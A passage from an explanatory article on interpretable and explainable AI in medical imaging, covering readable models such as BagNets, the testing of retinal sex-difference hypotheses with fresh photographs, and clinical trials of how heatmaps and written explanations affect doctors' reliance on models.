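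Unlike TCAV, a sparse autoencoder could in principle isolate a feature that has no name. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method recovered known anatomical structures from ecological images without using their labels, and leaves the discovery of new structures to future work. When experts cannot see a feature, switching off the autoencoder's units could still identify one that matters for the prediction, but experts might see nothing in common among the images that activate it most.

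### Models built to be readable

Rudin proposes avoiding these problems by building a model that people can follow from the start. For images, this usually means restricting how a neural network combines its evidence.

A *BagNet* scores many small patches separately and averages the results. If *eₚ* is the evidence from patch *p* and there are *N* patches, the score is

f = (1/N) Σₚ eₚ

The prediction is the average of the patch scores, so a heatmap of those scores is faithful by construction. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a BagNet, limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, that learned to tell closed outlines from open ones with nearly 90% accuracy, although the task seems to require seeing the whole shape. People could see from the heatmap that the model often recognised open outlines by the loose end of a short line.

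Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, trained a BagNet to predict sex from retinal photographs. It performed about as well as Inception-v3, an ordinary network that can combine information from across the image. Most of the evidence came from the optic disc, where patches mostly favoured "male", and the macula, where they mostly favoured "female".

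Small patches are therefore enough to predict sex about as well as the ordinary network did. This level of performance doesn't require the distance between the disc and the macula, which a BagNet cannot measure because no patch contains both. Inception-v3 might still use that distance, since examining a BagNet explains only the BagNet's predictions. This limitation matters more to someone auditing Inception-v3 than to a scientist who wants to know how male and female retinas differ.

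*Prototype networks* compare parts of an image with a small set of learned examples and add up the weighted similarities. *This actually looks like that* (2024) combines this idea with a BagNet to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. With only ten prototypes, it performed about as well as ordinary networks. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) uses units from a sparse autoencoder in a prototype model for pathology slides. Its reported performance is similar to that of leading models, and users can remove a misleading concept.

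These results weaken the objection that readable models must be less accurate. However, they come from the models' own developers, and drusen suit these models because a small patch can contain the whole sign. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) likewise report good accuracy for a BagNet that detects the small lesions of diabetic retinopathy. Such a model would have more difficulty with a signal that depends on how distant parts of an image relate. If the signal were spread everywhere, as race seems to be in chest X-rays, the model might predict it well but produce a heatmap that highlights no clear location.

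Only the final step of these models is readable, which also limits what they explain. A deep network still calculates each patch's score, and a BagNet does not show why a patch of the optic disc counts as male. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues say that further research must establish the exact nature of the evidence. A prototype gives the user an example, but the user has to guess whether the match depends on colour, texture or shape. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* (Ilanchezian, 2025) therefore treats BagNets and counterfactual images as complementary, since BagNets show which regions matter and counterfactuals show what changes in them.

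A *concept bottleneck* comes closer to what Rudin has in mind. One part of the model estimates named concepts from the image, such as vessel width and disc size, and a second, simple part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A doctor can check and correct each estimate. But the developers must choose the concepts in advance, so a bottleneck has the same limitation as TCAV. In the prostate experiment, a bottleneck restricted to the six named structures would have lost whatever unnamed evidence supported half of the pattern 4 areas.

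When the signal is hidden, this loss of accuracy can be informative. Suppose an ordinary network predicts sex with an AUC of 0.97, while a bottleneck using every retinal feature that ophthalmologists can name reaches 0.80. If the bottleneck estimates those features accurately, the gap suggests that the network uses something missing from the list, or combines the listed features in a way the bottleneck's simple second part cannot. Developers should train the two parts separately, because in joint training the estimate labelled "vessel width" can drift away from the true width and carry other information about sex, which would raise the bottleneck's AUC and hide the gap.

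## Turning a visual clue into a measured feature: sex in retinal photographs

Heatmaps and altered images can give an investigator a verbal clue, such as "the vessels look more prominent in men". To test it, the investigator has to choose a way to measure prominence, then compare men with women in photographs that were not used to find the clue. Delavari and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of sex in retinal photographs.

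### From pictures to fourteen hypotheses

They developed their network on 4,746 photographs, 3,146 from a public collection called ODIR and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. An ophthalmologist excluded photographs of diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. On new patients, the network had an AUC of 0.66 for the public photographs and 0.73 for those from Vancouver. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

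The researchers then made Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps, which mainly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. They also used *feature visualisation*, which starts from a photograph or random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's score for one answer. Raising the "male" score added thick, vessel-like tubes and sharpened the edge of the disc. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), also describes a dark ring appearing around the disc.

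These pictures are weak evidence by themselves. Guided Grad-CAM had failed the weight test on everyday images, and people can read different things into a feature visualisation. Delavari and colleagues used them only as a source of ideas, and relied on later measurements to reject the bad ones. They wrote down 14 hypotheses, each with a predicted direction:

- Men have a larger, brighter optic disc with a sharper edge, and a darker ring around it.
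- Vessels cover more of the retina in men. This made six hypotheses: one for the whole retina, one for each quadrant and one for the macula.
- Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea.
- Men's vessels have more branches, more nodes (the points where branches meet or end) and a greater total length.

Software traced the vessels and counted the branches. To measure the ring's brightness, the researchers shifted every photograph to the same average brightness, then averaged the brightness from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius. Without the shift, a ring could measure as dark only because the whole photograph was dark.

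### Why each test needed new photographs

If the men in the training set happened to have more vessel branches than the women, the network could learn this difference, the visualisation would show it, and counting branches in the same photographs would seem to confirm it. Counting branches in new photographs tests whether the difference holds beyond the training set.

They do not solve the problem of *multiple comparisons*. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the sexes did not differ. Someone who tests 14 false hypotheses this way has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one significant result, if the tests are independent.

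Delavari and colleagues therefore tested twice. They first compared 50 photographs from men with 50 from women and kept the significant differences without correcting for the number of tests. They then retested those differences, with that correction, on 400 more photographs from 297 patients. Even without the correction, a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing each test and so only a 0.25% chance of passing both.

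The correction, called the Benjamini-Hochberg method, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests, it multiplies the smallest by 9, the second by 9/2, the third by 9/3, and so on. This limits the expected share of false findings among the results that remain significant.

### What survived the second test

The table gives each difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation within each sex. For example, men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60, so *d* is about 0.27.

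| Measurement | *d*, first 100 photographs | *d*, next 400 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel branches | 1.073 | 0.272 | 0.016 |
| Vessel nodes | 0.981 | 0.299 | 0.014 |
| Total vessel length | 0.787 | 0.206 | 0.045 |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.712 | 0.119 | 0.177 |
| Vessel area, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.606 | 0.194 | 0.048 |
| Vessel area, whole retina | 0.590 | 0.007 | 0.416 |
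| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.554 | 0.021 (reversed) | 0.416 |
| Vessel area, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.513 | 0.049 (reversed) | 0.404 |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.349 | 0.243 | 0.023 |

Five differences survived. The difference in the ring shrank by about a third, and the other four were much smaller than they had first appeared. The first test made this shrinkage likely. With 50 photographs of each sex, a difference needed a *d* of at least 0.33 to be significant, so a true difference of 0.25 could pass only when chance exaggerated it. That would happen about a third of the time, so the procedure probably missed other real differences of this size.

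The evidence is weak for two of the five, vessel length and the upper quadrant. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had fixed the directions in advance, but two-sided tests would double their corrected values to about 0.09 and 0.10. The tests also seem to treat each photograph as independent, although some patients contributed more than one, which makes the p-values somewhat too small.

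The paper reports that nine measurements had p-values below 0.05 in the first test, but ten did. The second test also left out vessel coverage of the macula.

The dark ring might have come from minor irregularities around the disc, such as crescents of pigment. When Delavari and colleagues excluded photographs with any of four such irregularities, *d* fell from 0.243 to 0.196 and the p-value rose to 0.053. The difference was largest in the 36 photographs with a pigmented crescent (*d* = 0.911), so these crescents may account for some of the overall difference.

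### How much the five differences explain

An effect size can be converted into an AUC. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, with the same standard deviation *s* and averages that differ by *d* × *s*. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the difference between their values also follows a bell curve, with an average of *d* × *s* and a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The chance that the man has the higher value is therefore

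AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The largest surviving effect, 0.299 for nodes, gives an AUC of only 0.58.

If the five measurements were independent within each sex, their squared effect sizes would add up:

√(0.299² + 0.272² + 0.243² + 0.206² + 0.194²) = 0.55

This gives an AUC of 0.65. But a retina with more branches also has more nodes and usually more total length, so these measurements are correlated. When two measurements have the same *d* and a correlation of *r*, their combined effect is *d* × √(2/(1 + r)). With a correlation of 0.9, the second measurement raises the effect by only 3%. If we count the four vessel measurements as one, with an effect of 0.299, and add the ring, the AUC is 0.61. The true figure is probably below 0.65, although correlated measurements can occasionally do better than independent ones, when one cancels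 out noise in another.

The network's own AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 are not far above this. The comparison is rough, because the network's test patients were on average 56 and 82 years old, while those in the 400 measured photographs were on average 43. In the earlier version of the study, a more complex network had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79, but the researchers chose to explain the simpler one because its visualisations were easier to understand.

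The gap to Poplin and colleagues' AUC of 0.97 is very large. That AUC corresponds to a *d* of 2.66. For independent features, the squares of the *d* values add up, so reaching 2.66 would take more than 100 features with a *d* of 0.25 each. The best networks must therefore combine a very large number of faint differences, or use some stronger ones that this procedure did not find.

### Starting from what doctors already measure

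In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) started instead with 39 measurements that ophthalmologists already knew how to make. They compared these measurements in 76 men and 36 women, and did not examine any network.

Delavari and colleagues point out that this study did not correct for multiple comparisons. However, 25 of the 39 differences were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Most of the 25 were colour readings from eight neighbouring spots around the optic disc, so they amount to far fewer separate findings.

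A model combining seven of the measurements reached an AUC of 0.779. The abstract reports this as an accuracy of 77.9%, but the results section shows that it is an AUC, and Korot and colleagues also list it as one. Colour probably contributed much of this performance, since the amount of blue on the temple side of the disc had a *d* of about 0.95, which by the formula above gives an AUC of 0.75 on its own.

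In these photographs, the area around the disc was redder in men and had more green and blue in women. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this to men's thinner choroid, which lets its large red vessels show through more. This agrees with the darker ring that Delavari and colleagues found in men, and with the choroidal vessels that raised the "male" score in StylEx's altered images. Three different methods, applied to three groups of people, therefore found a similar change in a similar area.

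The underlying cause could be eye length, so a network that seems to recognise sex may partly be estimating the size of the eye. The men's eyes were on average 0.86 mm longer than the women's. The volunteers were young, Japanese and mostly short-sighted, and short-sighted people usually have long eyes. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes a score for how masculine a retina looks, based on measurements of this kind. Among people aged 40 or older, higher scores went with longer eyes, even within each sex.

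Other explanations are less well supported. Yamashita and colleagues attribute the bluer tint in women to a thicker retina, but *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's retinas are thinner at the macula, even after allowing for eye length. It also reports no sex difference in vessel density there, and notes that earlier studies disagree. That finding doesn't contradict the extra branches that Delavari and colleagues counted across the whole photograph, but it is a reason to repeat their count elsewhere.

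Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to Yamashita's group in a letter. Their network classified 82.9% of photographs correctly, even though they had adjusted the contrast in a way that largely removed the colour difference. Colour is therefore not necessary for fairly good performance. They also marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs and found that the sizes of the two areas and the distance between them hardly separated the sexes. Covering parts of the image led them to the vessels leaving the disc, which spread at different angles in men and women. Yamashita and colleagues had also found a difference in vessel angles. Delavari and colleagues did not measure angles, so their list of five is incomplete.

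Dieck and colleagues also tested a genetic explanation. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and would lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of women with the syndrome as female, so it did not seem to need the pattern.

### Teaching people the task

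Delavari and colleagues next taught the differences to the 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts who had performed at chance. In each trial, a participant saw one man's photograph and one woman's and chose the man's. The training took about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features followed by 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards, both groups chose correctly 66% of the time, up from 52%.

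Each trial paired a man's photograph with a woman's, so this score is directly comparable to an AUC. The trained participants therefore scored about as well as the network on the public photographs, but far below 0.97.

The researchers suggest that the participants had picked up everything the network had learned. Equal scores don't establish this, because people and networks can reach the same score using different cues. The participants' score of 66% was also slightly higher than the five measurements would allow, even if the measurements were independent. The participants may have seen the features more accurately than the software measured them, or learned other cues from the feedback. A comparison group that practised with feedback but was never told about the features could have separated these possibilities, but the study had none.

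Ipek Oruç, who led the study, thinks a score so far from 100% means there are more differences to discover, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). The small effect sizes are better evidence of undiscovered differences, since people might score 66% just because they judge the known features badly.

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on telling male chicks from female ones, which was thought to require long experience until researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature. Novices who knew the feature performed as well as professionals. Finding a feature may therefore be harder than learning to see it.

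Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz completed by 210 people. After a tutorial on vessel angles and 50 practice images, the average score was 54%, although the best participants reached about 70%. Participants judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than comparing a pair. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, so the format explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

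### Whether the network uses what people measured

The surviving differences are evidence that the photographs contain information about sex, but they don't establish that the network uses those differences. In the earlier version of their study, Delavari and colleagues say it does, reasoning that the hypotheses came from the network alone. Even so, a visualisation might suggest a dark ring, and men might really have darker rings, while the network responds to a texture that accompanies them.

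An easy first check is whether, among men, the network gives higher "male" scores to those with darker rings. This would fit Schirris and colleagues' standard that an explanation has to predict the model's output on new images, though it would still show only a correlation.

The decisive test is to change the measured feature alone. An investigator could darken the ring in a woman's photograph by the average difference between the sexes, 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three grey levels out of 256. If the "male" score rises, and rises further with a darker ring, the network uses the ring's brightness. Darkening an equally large area elsewhere should have less effect. The size of the rise would also show how much the prediction depends on the ring, which comparing men and women cannot show.

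Vessels are harder to edit because a new branch has to look natural. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) presents a method that describes each vessel as a series of smooth curves, changes only how twisted, long or wide the vessels are, and has a generator redraw the photograph. The scores of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy changed more when the edits were larger. A matched control had at most about a tenth of the effect, so flaws in the generated images are unlikely to have caused the change. The test also worked with classifiers for stroke and Alzheimer's disease, though the Alzheimer's group was small and its control less convincing.

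A network may also rely on the background between the vessels. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports an experiment on RETFound, one of the foundation models in Sharma's glaucoma study. The researchers evened out or suppressed the background's colour, contrast and brightness while preserving the vessels and the optic disc. RETFound's accuracy at classifying disease fell substantially from 80.6%, although part of the drop may have occurred because the altered photographs were unlike its training images.

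Both experiments concern disease. Recent work on sex has produced more clues, but they are untested. In 2025, Delavari and colleagues trained networks to predict sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, after matching men and women on age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, so the researchers suggested that diabetes may damage different parts of the retina in each sex. However, the BagNet trained to predict sex had already shown much the same split between disc and macula without any focus on diabetes. Researchers still need to test this idea with measurements and new photographs, which eliminated most of the original 14 hypotheses.

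Yamashita's group has kept refining its measurements, which identified sex correctly in 80.4% of cases in a later analysis. The group's 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still described the features the networks use for their predictions as elusive.

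## Giving explanations to clinicians: what experiments found

A darker ring around the optic disc is useful to a scientist studying how male and female eyes differ. A doctor instead has to decide what to do about one patient, given a score from a model that is sometimes wrong. An explanation helps if it makes the doctor more likely to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice.

Suppose the question is yes or no, and the model is right for a share *p* of patients. If the doctor follows a share *a* of its correct answers and overrules a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

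accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

*Underreliance* means rejecting correct advice, and *overreliance* means following wrong advice. A common cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the habit of letting a machine's answer replace one's own search for evidence.

The table uses invented numbers for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
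|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 20% | 80% | 92% |
| Discriminating explanation | 85% | 80% | 84% | 72% |

The persuasive explanation raises the doctor's accuracy only because the model is usually right, and the doctor misses most of the model's errors. The discriminating explanation gives the highest accuracy but the lowest agreement with the model, so researchers who measured only agreement would pick the wrong explanation.

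Trust has to be measured separately too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but no more accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanations with no real content earned about as much trust as genuine ones. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that explanations made clinicians more confident when estimating the length of a pregnancy from images, but didn't change their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

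### Heatmaps from a biased model

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw the model's ratings, and half also saw a heatmap.

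Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for example by making a model rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| | Model's rating alone | Rating and heatmap |
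|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance far more than the accurate models improved it. Clinicians recovered 2.2 points when they were shown a heatmap, but this was not statistically significant.

The heatmaps for the biased models showed evidence of a shortcut by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, so poor heatmaps do not explain this result. To use this evidence, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone is little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and then discount the rating. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that patients' demographics could systematically bias a model. Training might therefore help, although the trial did not test this.

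### Heatmaps for lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw a score from the model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

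Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps did not help radiologists find more disease, and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the normal X-rays without heatmaps and 77% with them. This improvement matters because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
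| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps made radiologists agree with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that the heatmaps persuaded radiologists but did not help them recognize the model's errors. The model's published detection rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the change in how often radiologists overruled those errors is uncertain.

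Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit to experts following more of the correct predictions and overruling more of the wrong ones, and Hatherley and colleagues repeat this claim in their defence of post-hoc explanations. It is true of the factory workers in a companion experiment but not of the radiologists. The 48 workers were looking for faults on circuit boards at a Siemens plant. Those with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without.

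Neither experiment had a group that worked without the model. So the experiments show that a heatmap improved on the score alone, but not that the radiologists did better with the model than without it.

### When doctors reject correct advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that a model's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is the double counting that the researchers in the hip fracture study simulated.

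Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested whether explanations reduce this problem. They asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read each scan in three sessions, once unaided, once with the model's answer, and once with the answer and marks on the scan. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 of the participants were radiologists, the rest were other doctors and trainees, and the model's answers were correct for 80% of the scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

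Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no advice. Someone who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. This figure combines the effects of the answer and the marks, and it leaves out the scans where the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues report that the marks reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. The marks did not make reading faster.

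The researchers conclude that underreliance did more damage than overreliance. This is partly due to the study's design. The model gave 40 correct answers and ten wrong ones, so each reader had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A less accurate model would shift this balance.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which doctors received correct advice with or without marks on the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the marks significantly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine, while radiologists improved only slightly. But an experiment with only correct advice cannot detect overreliance, which is a real risk. In another study, described in Springer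 Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

Language models can now explain a prediction in sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared such explanations with older kinds. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier was right about ten of them, and everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, some saw similar images with the predicted diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

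The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with answering without the classifier.

| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanations gave the best overall result because the classifier was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone when the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time.

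The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph with no list of options. Working alone, they gave the right first answer only 11.5% of the time. The classifier raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction and smallest, at 17.7 points, with written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference between the bare prediction and written explanations was not statistically significant.

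Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice. This is hard to judge because the physicians' baseline accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Switching from one wrong answer to another would also leave accuracy unchanged.

The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, and found more "deferential" people among the students. They counted anyone who was never right when the classifier was wrong as deferential. But a physician who ignored the classifier and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would miss two photographs that the classifier also got wrong 78% of the time, and would be counted as deferential. The comparison therefore partly measures who knew the answers.

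Written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without the classifier. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when they saw the written explanation before giving their own answer than when they answered first, although final accuracy did not clearly depend on the order.

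*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 76 dermatologists. The model was trained on features that dermatologists had marked, and it named the features behind each diagnosis and showed where they were. The participants' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw the explanation. Each person judged only 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four people improved and 20 got worse. They had already seen the same images without explanations, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

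### Why the results differ

There are reasons to be cautious about averaging these experiments and concluding that explanations help a little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of its total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The prediction helped, but the heatmap added no significant gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of a broader set of studies, found both positive and negative effects of explainability.

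The results probably vary partly because readers can check the highlighted area more easily in some tasks than in others. A factory worker can usually see that a component is missing where the heatmap points, but a radiologist may remain unsure after looking again at a faint shadow on a lung. This fits the difference in how often the two groups overruled wrong predictions, although the factory model was also much more accurate.

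Checking also takes effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the cost of engaging with an explanation against the risk of following the model blindly. We can write a simple version of this. Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* the harm the error would do, and *c* the cost of checking in time and attention. Checking is worthwhile if

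q × d × L > c

Busy doctors often seem to decide that explanations aren't worth reading. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 29 participants could open explanations for a model's findings on tissue images. Nearly half never opened one, and those who did looked for about four seconds. An explanation that works in an experiment where everyone has to look at it may have no effect in a clinic, where doctors can skip it.

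Less expert readers can gain more from correct advice, as doctors outside radiology did with X-rays, but they are also less able to recognise wrong advice. In the mole experiment, the people who deferred to the classifier had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing its advice, compared with 72.5% for the others.

Whether agreeing more with a model helps clinicians depends on how often the model is wrong. The radiologists in the lung study became more accurate because they agreed more with a model that was right on 90% of the images. In Jabbour's study, the models were built to be wrong, and clinicians who agreed with them became less accurate. An explanation that persuades clinicians to agree can therefore look useful in an experiment if the model is unusually accurate.

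In these experiments, whether an explanation was faithful or only plausible affected clinicians' accuracy less than one might expect. The biased models' heatmaps correctly showed that the models relied on irrelevant features, and clinicians were still misled. The written skin explanations had a different weakness, because GPT-4V justified whatever the classifier had predicted instead of describing how the classifier reached its prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's text cited the mole's asymmetry. This was plausible because the asymmetry was visible, and it led people to the wrong answer. A faithful explanation may let a reader catch such an error, but only if the reader knows what to look for.

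### What radiologists say they want

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees in one city. Forty-two of the 46 said they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most also said such a model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. When asked how they would judge a model's output, they put the model's performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

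These answers may seem contradictory because respondents want an explanation as a substitute for evidence of reliability, and need it less when they have that evidence. More than three-quarters of them called validation at other hospitals crucial.

If a model contradicted their diagnosis, 26 respondents said they would examine its explanation, and only three would dismiss its answer outright. Many would therefore turn to the explanation in the same situation where explanations did not help the clinicians in Jabbour's study. Among the senior radiologists, 86% worried about bias in the training data, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it.

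Most respondents, both senior and junior, said a model becomes explainable when it bases its predictions on relevant features, and most also wanted heatmaps. Counterfactual images were the least popular option, chosen by 33%. *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports another survey, of radiologists who use a commercial tool that flags brain bleeds, and concludes that fewer false alarms and better localisation might make the tool more acceptable. All these wishes make sense for findings that a radiologist can recognise once someone points to them.

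### What carries over to hidden signals

None of these trials tested a signal that experts cannot see. A trained person can see a lung lesion, a brain bleed or the irregular edge of a mole, so a mark on the image shows the reader where to look again, and the second look can confirm or rule out the finding. If a model predicts a patient's sex or heart attack risk from a retinal photograph and highlights the vessels, an ophthalmologist who looks at them again will see ordinary vessels whether the prediction is right or wrong.

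In the inequality above, *d* is then close to zero, and checking is not worth even four seconds. The heatmap can still change the doctor's mind, but only by persuasion. If it makes the doctor agree with the model more often by the same amount *x* whether the model is right or wrong, accuracy changes by

x × p − x × (1 − p) = x × (2p − 1)

If a model is right 80% of the time, raising a doctor's agreement with it by 10 percentage points raises the doctor's accuracy by 6 points. The doctor could get the same benefit by learning how often the model is right and relying on it more. That would also be safer, because the doctor would have a reason to be more cautious at a hospital where nobody had measured the model's accuracy.

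In the closest experiment, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each predicted whether lung cancer would be brought under control in ten patients, which no doctor can see in advance. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation. Because they saw both together, the explanation may have contributed nothing. The model was also simple, and it used features chosen from medical knowledge, which the physicians could interpret. The pregnancy study is also relevant because it involved estimating a number rather than finding a visible lesion. Explanations in that study brought no significant gain over the prediction alone, and some clinicians did worse with them.

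A heatmap could still help a doctor reject some predictions. If it highlights the black border of a retinal photograph, a marker in the corner of an X-ray or a blurred patch, the doctor can see that something is wrong without knowing what the true signal looks like. Jabbour's results suggest that doctors would need training to do this reliably. Developers can also look for such problems across thousands of images before any doctor uses the model.

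A measured feature offers more because a doctor can check it. If investigators have established that a prediction depends on the brightness of a ring around the optic disc, the software can outline the ring and report its brightness alongside the normal range. The doctor can then check that the outline is in the right place and that no pigmented crescent has distorted the measurement. This would restore some of the value of a second look, but only for the part of the prediction that the measurement explains. That part is still small when a model predicts sex from retinal photographs.

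A trial could test this using a model that relies on a signal experts cannot see, with the model's errors included at a realistic rate. One group of doctors would receive only the prediction. The other groups would also receive either the model's accuracy on similar patients, the real heatmap, or a heatmap from a different patient. If the real heatmaps did not help doctors tell right predictions from wrong ones any better than the mismatched heatmaps did, their only effect would be to make the predictions more persuasive.

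## Deciding whether a prediction can be used without a known mechanism

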